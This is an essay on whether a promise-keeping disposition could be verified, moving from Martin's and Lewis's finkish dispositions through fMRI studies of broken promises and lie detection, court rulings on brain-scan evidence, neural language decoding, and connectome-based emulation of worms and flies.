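Dispositions are difficult to define. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a traveller is disposed to pay if he would pay when asked.

The philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple analysis in 1994. He imagined attaching a machine called an "electro-fink" to a dead wire. The machine makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. A current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple analysis implies that the wire is already live, which is false. In reverse, the machine makes a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live beforehand, although touching it would never produce a current. Martin called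 a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish when tested.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. If anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell to toughen it. Lewis argues that the glass is still fragile, because it is exactly like every other glass from the same production line, and whether something is fragile depends on what it is like in itself.

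Lewis repairs the analysis by referring to whatever property underlies the disposition, such as the structure of the glass. On his version, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that would, *if the glass kept it long enough*, combine with the blow to break the glass. This property must also be everything the glass itself contributes to the breaking. The sorcerer's glass passes this test. A sturdy glass that would become fragile when struck fails it, because its present structure wouldn't be enough to make it break.

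Scanning could affect a person's resolve in a similar way. Suppose a man intends to repay his sister but cannot bear to be distrusted. If she scanned him, he would feel so insulted that he would stop caring about the debt. The scan would correctly show that he didn't intend to repay her, and she might wrongly conclude that he never had. By the reasoning behind Lewis's repair, he was resolved until the scan began, because he would have repaid her if his attitude had not changed. But his sister could not verify his resolve by scanning him, because the scan would destroy it.

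A faster scan might solve her problem. Lewis notes that a finkish disposition needn't vanish instantly, and compares the reversed electro-fink to a circuit-breaker, which can cut off a current before it has flowed long enough to kill anyone. Resentment also takes time to build, so a quick scan might detect the man's resolve before he lost it. But he would still lose it soon afterwards, leaving his sister with an accurate record of an intention he no longer had. She would do better to trust him, or to scan him without his knowledge if she could be sure that he would never find out.

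In the reverse case, a woman carelessly promises to repay a friend. In the scanner, she thinks seriously about the debt for the first time and decides to pay it. The scanner correctly finds that she is resolved, but this doesn't show that she was sincere when she promised. If her resolve lasts, her friend has no reason to mind how it began. If it fades when she gets home, the result will mislead him, and scanning her again might only revive it briefly. He could learn more by checking whether she has put any money aside since the first scan.

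Resolve can also disappear when the time comes to act on it, even if nobody uses a scanner. Suppose the traveller is grateful to his rescuer and ready to pay, but hates being asked for money. When she asks him for it in town, he takes offence and walks off. On Lewis's analysis, he was disposed to pay when asked, so a scan in the desert that showed this disposition would have been accurate, but she would still have lost her money. To decide whether to pick him up, she needed to know whether he would pay if she asked. The simple analysis wrongly equates this with whether he was disposed to pay when asked.

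What happens may also depend on other people's dispositions. Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to annoy because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. Similarly, a hopeless borrower may be safe to lend to because his mother always pays his debts. The most a scan of his brain could show in his favour is that he expects her to pay this one.

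*Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised (2018)* objects that Lewis's repair doesn't handle "masking", in which something blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition, as an antidote blocks a poison. If a borrower's bank freezes her account on the day her payment is due, she may not pay even though she is as resolved as ever. Lewis thought that such cases only require a fuller description of the stimulus. A poison is disposed to kill people who take it without the antidote, and the borrower is disposed to pay if she can get at her money. On either view, her lender has to know whether she can get at her money, as well as what is in her brain, to predict whether she will pay.

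### What a complete description leaves out

The last step in the argument for scanning is to infer what a person will do from her state of mind. Dennett describes how physics could in principle be used to predict what a system will do, given how it is made, what will act on it from outside, and the laws of physics. Even a perfect scan would show only how the person is made. It wouldn't show what will happen to her before she has to keep her promise.

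Suppose a woman borrows money from a colleague, fully intending to repay it, and learns a month later that she missed a promotion because of a lie he told. Nothing in her brain when she took the loan could have shown that she would hear this. A complete description of her might reveal how she would react to such news, but her colleague would have to think to ask. He would also have to ask about everything else she might learn before the money was due, and about how one discovery might change her reaction to the next.

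It is also harder to predict what a person will do in a situation he has never faced. A clerk who has never been offered more than a free lunch may sincerely promise never to take a bribe. Then someone offers him enough to pay for his daughter's operation. The state of his brain when he promised may have largely determined how he would respond. But a reading scan that relied on patterns in his past decisions would have little to go on, because he had never faced a choice like this one.

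Chance may also limit prediction. Dennett sets aside the random events that quantum physics allows, and whether they affect people's decisions is an open question. If they do, even a complete description would give only probabilities, and small risks add up over a long commitment. Suppose a borrower has a 99% chance of making each monthly payment, whatever happened in earlier months. Her chance of making every payment on a thirty-year mortgage is less than 3%. For that chance to reach 50%, she would need to be about 99.8% reliable each month.

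Hearing a prediction can give a person new information that changes what she does. For example, a smoker who hears that she will accept cigarettes at parties may stay at home instead. A lender could try to allow for this by working out how a borrower would react to each thing the lender might tell him. But some borrowers might be so contrary that they would repay if told they wouldn't, and refuse if told they would. The lender could still make a correct prediction about such a borrower, but only by keeping it from him.

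## What brain scans have shown about intentions, promises and lies

*The Neural Circuitry of a Broken Promise* (Baumgartner, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2009) reports the experiment that comes closest to scanning a promise. In Zurich, the researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure brain activity while participants made promises that some of them later broke. fMRI tracks changes in the blood's oxygen. Busy neurons need more oxygen, so these changes indirectly show which parts of the brain are working harder.

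### A promise in the scanner

The participants played a trust game. In each round, an investor starts with two units of money and a trustee with none. The investor can keep the two units or give them to the trustee. If he gives them, the experimenters multiply them by five, and the trustee either returns half of the ten units or keeps them all. In half of the 24 rounds, the trustee had first promised to share always, mostly, sometimes or never, and the investor saw this promise before deciding. The promise wasn't binding, and the trustee faced a new, anonymous partner every time, so cheating couldn't damage his reputation.

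This puts the trustee in the same position as the hitchhiker in the desert, though with much less money at stake. He gained about 1.25 Swiss francs by keeping everything instead of sharing.

The team scanned 34 male students in the trustee's role and analysed the results for 26 of them. Nearly all promised to share always or most of the time. One group then shared almost every time, and the other almost never did. The two groups made equally strong promises, took about three seconds to choose them, and gave similar answers on personality questionnaires. Investors trusted both groups equally often.

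While they were promising, the men who would later cheat showed more activity than those who kept their word in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area that researchers associate with conflict between possible responses, and in an area around the front of the insula, which they associate with unpleasant bodily feelings. To check whether this was just a general difference between selfish and generous men, the team compared how much each group's activity changed between rounds with a promise and rounds without one. They concluded that the cheats already intended to break their promises and felt uncomfortable about it. They speculated that this reaction might be difficult or even impossible to suppress.

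Baumgartner and colleagues wrote that brain activity could "predict" a breach, but they didn't report how often such predictions would be correct. They already knew who had cheated, and they showed that the two groups' brain activity differed on average. They didn't work out a rule from some of the men and test it on others, so the study can't show how well the pattern would sort a new person. They also reported correlations of around −0.7 between how often a man shared and how active these areas were. Those correlations probably overstate the relationship, because the team had chosen the areas by looking for a difference between men who shared and men who didn't.

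Even if the brain findings are taken at face value, an investor would have predicted whether a trustee would keep his promise better by watching him play a few rounds with no promise than by seeing his scan. How often the men shared after promising correlated at 0.89 with how often they shared without promising.

This makes it hard to say whether the scan detected an intention to break a particular promise or how promising feels to a man who is inclined to keep the money whether or not he has given his word.

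The team found no area that was more active in the honest men at any stage of the game. If this is right, a scan of this kind could detect only signs of discomfort, so a cheat who felt none would pass as honest.

### Later studies of promises

Jiménez, Mercadillo and colleagues (2022) used a similar game in Mexico City for *Social closeness modulates brain dynamics during trust anticipation*. They scanned 30 people who believed they were playing with a friend, a stranger and a computer. Participants returned the money in 85% of rounds after making a promise and 69% of rounds without one. The team expected promising to change activity in the same two areas as in Zurich, but found no significant difference anywhere in the brain between rounds with and without a promise, or between rounds in which people returned the money and rounds in which they kept it.

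This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to verify promises with brain scans, but it doesn't refute the Zurich finding. That finding came from comparing people who kept their promises with people who broke them. Jiménez and colleagues didn't make that comparison, and they used imaginary money.

Baumgartner took part in a follow-up that used a computer mouse instead of a scanner. In *Distinct Patterns of Cognitive Conflict Dynamics in Promise Keepers and Promise Breakers*, Calluso, Saulin and colleagues (2018) asked 47 students to click "yes" or "no" when the time came to share. The cursor tends to bend towards a tempting option on its way to the other button. Twenty-three of the students kept every promise to always share, and their cursors moved in fairly straight lines. The other 24 sometimes or always broke such promises, and their cursors curved both when they broke a promise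 and when they kept one.

If the brain activity in the Zurich study reflected the same conflict, it would help identify people who are tempted to cheat, but not predict when they will give in. A borrower who is tempted every month but always pays would look much like one who is tempted and defaults.

The insula is also active in too many situations to serve as a sign of bad faith. Chang, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Triangulating the neural, psychological, and economic bases of guilt aversion*, found that it was one of the areas that support cooperation when people decide whether to honour a partner's trust. According to *The Critical Role of the Right Dorsal and Ventral Anterior Insula*, a study of trust and fairness games, the front of the right insula responds to whatever is important or striking in many kinds of task. A sincere woman anxious about letting her friend down might therefore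 produce the same signal as a cheat.

A later study by Baumgartner's group, described in the review *A neural trait approach to exploring individual differences in social preferences*, points towards a lasting trait. The group recorded the brain's electrical activity while people rested, and separately had them make promises in a trust game. People who deceived their partners more had *less* resting activity in the front of the insula. Nobody was making promises during the recording, so it can't have picked up an intention to break one.

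Bodily signs of stress have given a mixed result. In *Predicting Dishonesty When the Stakes Are High*, a study from 2022, pairs of adults talked face to face before playing a trust game that began with $120. Nearly every pair agreed to cooperate, but about a third of the players then broke their word. A stress hormone and sweating during the conversation predicted which of the first movers would break theirs. This finding may not apply to the hitchhiker, who moves second, after the driver has taken the risk.

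### Decoding a hidden choice

More recent studies usually use a classifier, a program that sorts brain scans into categories. Researchers start with scans whose category they already know, and label each one, for example as "lie" or "truth". They divide the brain into thousands of small cubes and record how active each cube was. The program then searches for a combination of activity levels that separates the two sets of scans. No single cube needs to differ much, because many small differences can add up.

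The researchers must then test the program on scans it wasn't trained on. With forty participants, for example, they can train it on thirty-nine, test it on the fortieth, and repeat this until each person has been the test case. Otherwise, the program's accuracy might only reflect quirks of the people in the training set. With two equally common categories, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

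In *Reading hidden intentions in the human brain* (2007), John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked eight people to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers that hadn't yet appeared. After a delay of several seconds, the participants saw the numbers and picked their answer from a set of four, which revealed what they had decided. Using activity from the front of the brain during the delay, a classifier identified the decision correctly 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The participants didn't yet know the numbers or which button they would press, so the classifier could not simply have been detecting a calculation or a planned movement.

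In a 2013 study, Haynes's group tried to predict the same kind of choice a few seconds before people reported having made it, with around 60% accuracy. This was better than chance, but too weak to be much use in judging a single decision.

These are real intentions, but they are much simpler than an intention to repay a loan. The participants carried them out within seconds, had nothing to gain by changing their minds, and had no reason to hide them. The experimenters had also fixed the two options in advance. If a participant had decided to multiply, the classifier would have labelled the intention "add" or "subtract".

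A second group studied the difference between committing a crime *knowingly* and committing it *recklessly*. Many American states punish knowing crimes more severely. Suppose a man asks to borrow his neighbour's car. If he reads an email refusing permission and takes the car anyway, he acts knowingly. If he takes it without checking his email, aware that the answer may well be no, he acts recklessly.

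*Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain* (Vilares, Wesley and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a classifier could tell knowledge from recklessness. Jones, Montague and Yaffe, three members of the team, later explained the experiment to lawyers in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (2020). Forty people repeatedly decided whether to carry a briefcase through a checkpoint for money. Sometimes they saw one briefcase and knew that it held contraband. At other times they saw two to five briefcases, only one of which held contraband, and would get one at random. They also saw how likely the guards were to search them.

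The classifier was right 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but only for the half of the participants who learned about the guards first. For those who learned about the briefcases first, it was right 32.1% of the time. Jones and colleagues still regard the first result as evidence that knowledge and recklessness differ in the brain, and they note that in earlier research people asked to sort such cases did little better than chance. But changing the order of two pictures shouldn't affect whether someone knows what is in her briefcase. Brain areas whose activity predicted recklessness included the occipital cortex, which processes vision, so the classifier may partly have been detecting how many briefcases people were looking at.

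The team are cautious about using their method in court, because it can only classify a person's state of mind during the scan, and a defendant is scanned months after the crime. The same limit applies to promises. If a borrower defaults in June, scanning him in July won't reveal whether he was sincere when he signed the loan in January.

### Why lies are hard to isolate

Lie detection looks like an easier problem, because researchers can find out which statements are false. Early results were encouraging. In a 2005 study, Andrew Kozel and colleagues had participants take a ring or a watch from a drawer and then deny taking it while in the scanner. The researchers identified which object the person had taken in 28 of 31 cases.

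But the participants lied because the experimenters had told them to, so they weren't betraying anyone's trust or trying to gain at somebody else's expense. As Baumgartner and colleagues point out, participants in earlier studies knew that they couldn't really harm the experimenter by lying. They may also have had to remember when to lie, which takes effort. A classifier trained on these scans might detect that someone is following an unusual instruction, which a real cheat isn't doing.

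*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, an overview from 2012, reports that the early studies did not fully replicate one another's findings, even when they used similar procedures, although most found extra activity somewhere in the prefrontal cortex. The concealed information test looks for signs that a person *recognises* something, such as a murder weapon, without judging whether any particular statement is a lie. It would be little use for promises, because a sincere borrower and a dishonest one both recognise the loan.

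In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) let people lie for their own reasons. In each round, a participant saw two ways of dividing some money with a partner, for example $10 for herself and $7 for him, or the reverse. Her partner had to choose between them without seeing the amounts, so he depended on her advice. She could tell him truthfully which option would earn him more, or lie to get the larger share.

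The team trained a classifier on 32 of the 33 participants at a time and tested it on the one left out. For each person, the classifier compared an average scan from her lies with an average scan from her truthful messages. It correctly told the two apart for 78.8% of the participants, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The team then used the same classifier on a second game with the same amounts of money, in which the participant could only send messages such as "I prefer that you choose option A". She could still be selfish, but she couldn't lie, because the message made no claim about what her partner would earn. The classifier separated selfish from unselfish messages 69.7% of the time, which was not significantly worse than its result for lies. It did no better than chance at separating lies from messages that were merely selfish. The classifier had therefore mostly been detecting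 something other than lying, such as wanting the money or feeling awkward about taking it.

Mistaking selfishness for insincerity would be a serious fault in a scan for promises. A man who repays his sister only because he hopes to inherit her house is selfish, but he may be sincere in promising to pay.

Lee and colleagues also developed a partial remedy. They retrained the classifier to detect lies in the first game while doing no better than chance in the second. The new version could tell deceptive choices from selfish ones. After this correction, some areas, such as the primary visual cortex, carried no useful information, but several areas that earlier research had linked to deception still carried some. So there may be a signal specific to lying, at least in this game. But the correction removes only what the two games have in common. Lying might also differ from selfishness in ways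 that a sincere but nervous person would share with a liar, such as fear of getting caught.

The 78.8% figure also comes from averaging many of a person's lies and many of her truths, which researchers can do only if they already know which are which. A lender would want to judge one promise. When the team tried to classify single messages, the classifier gave a randomly chosen lie a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true message 56.6% of the time.

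Effort can also be mistaken for deception. Many researchers have assumed that lying requires people to suppress the truth, and so have looked for activity in brain areas involved in self-control. *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2021) describes evidence that these areas help honest people to cheat, but help habitual cheats to be honest. Someone who usually breaks his promises but is now trying hard to change could therefore look as if he were lying.

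For a lender, missing a liar is worse than wrongly accusing an honest borrower. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* tested 32 people with a method that measures blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light through the skull. The method could identify people who seldom lied, but not people who lied often. Frequent liars, whom a lender most needs to identify, presumably find lying easier.

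Researchers have also studied people who deceive by telling the truth. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, some players sent a true message because they expected the other player not to believe it. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment of this kind in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* and found that intending to deceive, whether by a true message or a false one, went with more activity in areas that included the temporoparietal junction. This is promising because it suggests a scan might detect an intention to deceive as well as a false statement. But people also use that area to work out what others are thinking, which honest negotiators do all the time.

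All these figures come from volunteers who cooperated with the researchers. In a 2011 study, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues identified every cooperative participant who was concealing something. People with something to hide have the most reason to try to defeat such a test, and when participants did so, its accuracy fell to 33%.

### What a scan that was right 90% of the time would show

Even if engineers overcame these difficulties, and a lender could scan borrowers with a machine that correctly classified 90% of sincere people and 90% of insincere people, it would still misclassify a surprising number of sincere borrowers as insincere.

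If the lender scans 1,000 people and 5% of them are insincere, there are 50 insincere people and 950 sincere ones. The machine flags 45 of the 50 insincere people. It also wrongly flags 10% of the sincere ones, or 95 people. Of the 140 people it flags, only about a third are insincere.

The lender might still be pleased, because only five of the 860 people who pass are insincere, which reduces the proportion of cheats among her customers from 5% to about 0.6%. Whether this justifies the scan depends on what happens to the 95 honest people who fail it, since asking them for a guarantor would inconvenience them, but publicly calling them liars would seriously wrong them.

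She could scan the 140 people again. If the machine's errors were random, she would expect it to flag about 41 of the insincere people a second time and only nine or ten of the sincere ones, so four-fifths of those who failed twice would be insincere. But the errors may well not be random. If the machine flagged a sincere man because talking about money makes him anxious, it will probably flag him again.

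These figures also depend on how common insincerity is. If a third of borrowers were insincere, the same share as broke their promises in the $120 trust game, about 82% of the people flagged would be insincere. If only 5% were insincere and the machine were 71% accurate, as in the best result for hidden arithmetic, about 11% of those flagged would be.

### What courts decided

American courts considered fMRI lie detection several times in the early 2010s. The most detailed decision concerned Lorne Semrau, a Tennessee psychologist accused of defrauding public health insurers. Prosecutors had to prove that he had done so knowingly, and he wanted to use brain scans to show he had acted in good faith.

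A company called Cephos scanned Semrau twice, asking about a different part of the charges each time. Its founder, Steven Laken, judged him truthful in one scan and deceptive in the other. Laken thought tiredness had spoiled the unfavourable result, so he scanned Semrau again and this time judged him truthful. In court, Laken said he could assess Semrau's answers only as a whole and couldn't tell whether any particular answer was truthful.

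The trial court in Semrau's case excluded the brain scans in 2010, partly because nobody knew how often the method went wrong outside the laboratory. The jury convicted him, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2012. A Brooklyn judge had already refused to admit a scan in an employment case, reasoning that it is the jury's job to decide whether to believe a witness. A Maryland judge excluded a scan from a murder trial in 2012.

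The Brooklyn judge's objection would apply even to an accurate scanner. The judges in Semrau's case were mostly concerned with reliability, which better research could in principle improve.

A court in Pune, India, went further in 2008, when it convicted a woman of poisoning her former fiancé and relied partly on a test of her brain's electrical activity. The test supposedly showed that she remembered committing the crime. Two years later, in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, India's Supreme Court ruled that investigators could not force people to take such tests.

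### Reading words from the brain

Language decoding has advanced faster than lie detection, largely because it may restore communication to people who cannot speak. The most accurate systems use electrodes implanted in the brain. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. When he tried to talk, their system identified 97.5% of his words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000.

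He was trying to speak aloud, and he wanted the system to understand him. Reading silent thoughts would come closer to what the driver in the desert needs. Erin Kunz and colleagues studied this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), with four people who had severe paralysis or difficulty speaking and already had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. The participants imagined saying sentences the researchers gave them. The system got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26% and 54% wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000.

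Kunz's team also looked for inner speech they hadn't asked participants to produce. When participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the system picked up traces of number words. It worked much less well on open-ended thoughts. The team also built a safeguard that kept the system off until the user imagined a chosen password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

Decoding without surgery is less accurate. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues trained an fMRI decoder on three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories in the scanner. They designed it to recover the gist of what people heard, and sometimes it did. When one participant heard a speaker say that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not even started learning to drive. Word for word, however, more than nine-tenths of its output was wrong. It also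 failed on people it hadn't been trained on, and when participants resisted.

In 2025, Tang and Alexander Huth shortened the training to about an hour. They recorded a new participant's brain activity while she watched silent films, matched it to that of earlier participants, and adapted those participants' decoders for her. The adapted decoders were less accurate than a fully trained one, but she didn't have to listen to any stories beforehand.

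Also in 2025, a team at the technology company Meta recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed sentences from memory. The team measured the magnetic fields around some volunteers' heads and the electrical activity on others' scalps. The magnetic recordings gave better results. Using them, the team's program got 32% of the characters wrong on average, and 19% wrong for the best participants. The program relied partly on activity related to moving the fingers, so it wouldn't work on someone who only thought about a sentence.

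That year, Tomoyasu Horikawa published *Mind captioning*, a study in which six people watched short videos and later recalled them. His system wrote descriptions of the videos from their brain activity. For some participants, these descriptions identified the video they were recalling from among a hundred nearly 40% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The participants weren't trying to put anything into words, so this is closer to reading a thought than decoding speech is. But they spent many hours in the scanner and recalled videos he had chosen.

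All of this depended on willing participants, so a lender couldn't use any of these methods to read a reluctant borrower's thoughts in five minutes.

### From a sentence to a motive

Suppose a later decoder does work on reluctant borrowers. A man asks his sister for a loan, and the decoder correctly reports that he is silently saying, "I'll pay her back on Friday." He might be deciding to repay her. He might also be saying the same words because he is practising what he is about to tell her, remembering what he said the last time he borrowed money, or trying to reassure himself about a debt he expects to avoid.

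The decoder would have found a judgment, in Dennett's sense, or perhaps only a string of words. A more accurate decoder wouldn't help, because the sister would still have to know how her brother was using the sentence. His motive might not even be a sentence. He might repay her because he can't bear to disappoint her, without ever putting that into words for himself.

Kim and Kim (2021) tried to measure motives more directly in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*. They studied white lies that help both the liar and someone else. For example, a woman who tells a colleague that his dull presentation was excellent may want to cheer him up, or she may want his support for her promotion. They scanned people telling lies of this kind and compared the patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, with patterns from the same people's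 clearly selfish and clearly altruistic lies. The more the pattern for a white lie resembled the pattern for a selfish one, the more selfish they took its motive to be.

This is closer to what the sister wants to know, because it separates people who say the same thing for different reasons, but the answer is hard to check. Kim and Kim found that people whose white lies looked more like selfish ones in one part of this area told those lies faster, which fits their interpretation. But a fast answer could have other causes, and the resemblance might come from something that accompanies selfish lies, such as looking forward to a reward. Lee's team could test their classifier on lies because they knew which messages were false. To test a motive detector the same way, researchers would need to know the real reason behind at least some white lies.

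## Whether complete access to a mind's mechanism is enough to read it

Each small cube of brain in an fMRI scan contains many thousands of neurons. A much better machine might record every neuron and connection. A lender with such a record of a borrower's brain would have every detail of the mechanism behind his decisions, but she might still not know whether he meant to repay her.

Chess programs show the difference between having a mechanism and understanding it. Anyone who installs one has all its instructions, but if she opens the file, she will find millions of ones and zeros that don't help her see why the program moved its knight. The easiest way to find out what it will do in a given position is to let it play from there. Similarly, a lender could run a copy of the borrower and, without reading any of its thoughts, see whether it repaid a loan.

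To *read* the borrower, engineers would have to capture the right details, and somebody would then have to work out what those details meant.

### What a copying scan might lose

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style and opinions well, but it would be a simulation. If someone asked it about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that she didn't have it. The difference matters to a lender because she may need to know something the borrower kept out of his diary.

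The most likely way to make an emulation begins with preserving the brain, using chemicals that fix its structure in place and stop all electrical activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of these methods, argues that long-term memories and personality don't depend on continuous activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients wake up with their long-term memories and personality largely intact. Short-term memories are more likely to depend on temporary states that preservation destroys. So if a man made a promise a minute before his brain was preserved, his copy might not remember it.

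Technicians then cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The pictures show the shapes of neurons and the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another, but they show little about the molecules that determine how strong those signals are. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing these pictures for a human brain would take at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

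Software then traces each neuron's branches from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) warns that if the tracing misses connections, the copy could have lost or distorted memories, much like a patient with amnesia. Such an error might, for example, make the copy forget that he owes his sister money, even though he still remembers her.

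The resulting map still doesn't show how readily each neuron fires or how its connections change with experience. Ideally, researchers would have recorded the same brain at work before preserving it. Otherwise they have to use typical values from similar cells, which could erase differences between people. For example, Linssen and Koene mention a common gene variant that affects how the brain breaks down dopamine and has been linked to better working memory. A model that gave everyone the same dopamine system would lose this difference.

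Finally, a computer has to run the model. It calculates the brain's state in small time steps and stores each value with limited precision. Halving the time step typically doubles the computation, so whoever pays for the computer has a reason to use longer steps and accept some error. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer several versions of the same person at different prices. A lender might then have to check whether the cheaper version keeps promises as reliably as the expensive one.

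### The worm whose wiring everyone knows

The millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test of whether a wiring diagram is enough to explain a nervous system, because it has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its connections in 1986, after 15 years of work. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011 to build a working model of the whole animal, can reproduce basic crawling but not learning or finding food by smell. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag path and some simple responses to its surroundings.

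In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues directly tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its brain activity. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a flash of light and glow when active. In 113 of these worms, they switched on one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, and watched which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. They then built a computer model from the wiring diagram, stimulated the same neurons in it, and compared its responses with those of the real worms.

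Neuron pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the rest, but overall its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Many directly connected neurons showed no sign of influencing each other, and some with no strong connection produced large responses. The team then adjusted the strength of every connection in the model, and whether it excited or suppressed the next neuron, to best fit their own measurements. The agreement improved but remained poor.

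Part of the explanation is that neurons can also communicate without wires. A neuron called RID has only a few weak connections to others, but many neurons responded when the team switched it on. Three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants that cannot release certain signalling chemicals properly. RID apparently reaches these neurons by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid, which the wiring diagram cannot show.

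Some of the disagreement could also come from wrong assumptions in the model, and the engineered worms were less active than ordinary ones. Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting chemicals may particularly suit a tiny animal, since they would have further to travel in a larger brain. But mammals use such chemicals too, and nobody knows how much an emulation would lose by leaving them out.

The measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, but measuring a borrower's brain in the same way would mean stimulating about 86 billion neurons one by one. Even with the worm, the team had to combine results from many animals, and the same pair of neurons often responded differently in different worms or on different attempts. The atlas therefore describes a typical worm, whereas a lender needs to know about a particular borrower.

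Other researchers have had more success with a smaller task. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of a core group of neurons that help control the worm's movement. Zanichelli and colleagues report that networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The networks learned patterns in the recordings without modelling how the neurons produce them, so they are closer to simulations than emulations.

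### Flies that find food

Models of the fruit fly brain have done surprisingly well, considering how much they leave out. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes one with more than 125,000 neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, while the total gradually leaks away. If the total reaches a threshold, which is the same for every neuron, the neuron fires and resets. The team set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its feeding tube.

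Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) write in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that experiments on live flies confirmed most of this model's predictions about feeding and grooming. They used the same simple neurons in a larger model of 172,433 cells, covering the nerve cord as well as the brain, and put it in a simulated body. Without any training, the simulated fly found 95% of the odour sources hidden behind obstacles in nine arenas. It found only 18% when they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, and 2% when they replayed the original simulated fly's leg commands with its senses switched off. The success therefore depended on the fly's real wiring and on what the simulated fly was sensing, though the researchers had written the rules that turned smells into neural signals and neural signals into steps.

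They also chose 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and wrote down in advance what would count as a success. Seven passed. Two of the seven involved steering neurons, and passed because these neurons sent stronger signals to the legs on the correct side. In the simulated body, however, stronger signals on one side make the fly turn away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

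The failures show what the map was missing. In a real fly, the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off passes its signal on largely through an electrical junction. The map recorded only 13 chemical synapses there, and the signal didn't get through until the researchers added the junction by hand. Software had also predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and it was wrong about two large cells that normally reduce activity in the fly's memory centre, so in the model they increased it. Any odour activated 68% of the cells in that area, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, and different odours produced nearly the same pattern. To get a realistic response, the team had to weaken one class of connections to 15% of its original strength.

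Someone checking a fly model can spot such errors because biologists know how flies behave. A similar error in a model of a borrower might make the model more impulsive, and the lender would have no independent way to tell whether the impulsiveness came from the borrower or from the software.

Some publicity about flies has gone well beyond this evidence. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks, grooms itself and eats, and called it a brain upload. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model came from Shiu's published work, and that Eon had not yet released the new part, which linked the brain to the body. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the only measured data in Shiu's model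 are which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. The rest comes from another model's predictions or from a single value applied to the whole brain.

A new map of over 166,000 neurons in a male fly's nervous system (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*) set off a craze for connecting fly brains to video games. Mineault (2026) concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine didn't show a full path from sensing to moving. The maker of one, in which a fly seems to play a rhythm game, admitted that it worked on only one song and hardly used the fly's vision.

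### Mice and people

Work on mammals is at a much earlier stage. The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked the tracing for only a small fraction of those neurons. For a similar-sized piece of human cortex, Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have fully checked 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells.

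The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain could take 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing at least $7 billion. The article estimates that about five years and $100 million would now be enough, thanks to better microscopy and software that does most of the checking. Eon said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse's 70 million neurons within two years. But researchers have had a complete map for the worm for decades and still can't emulate it.

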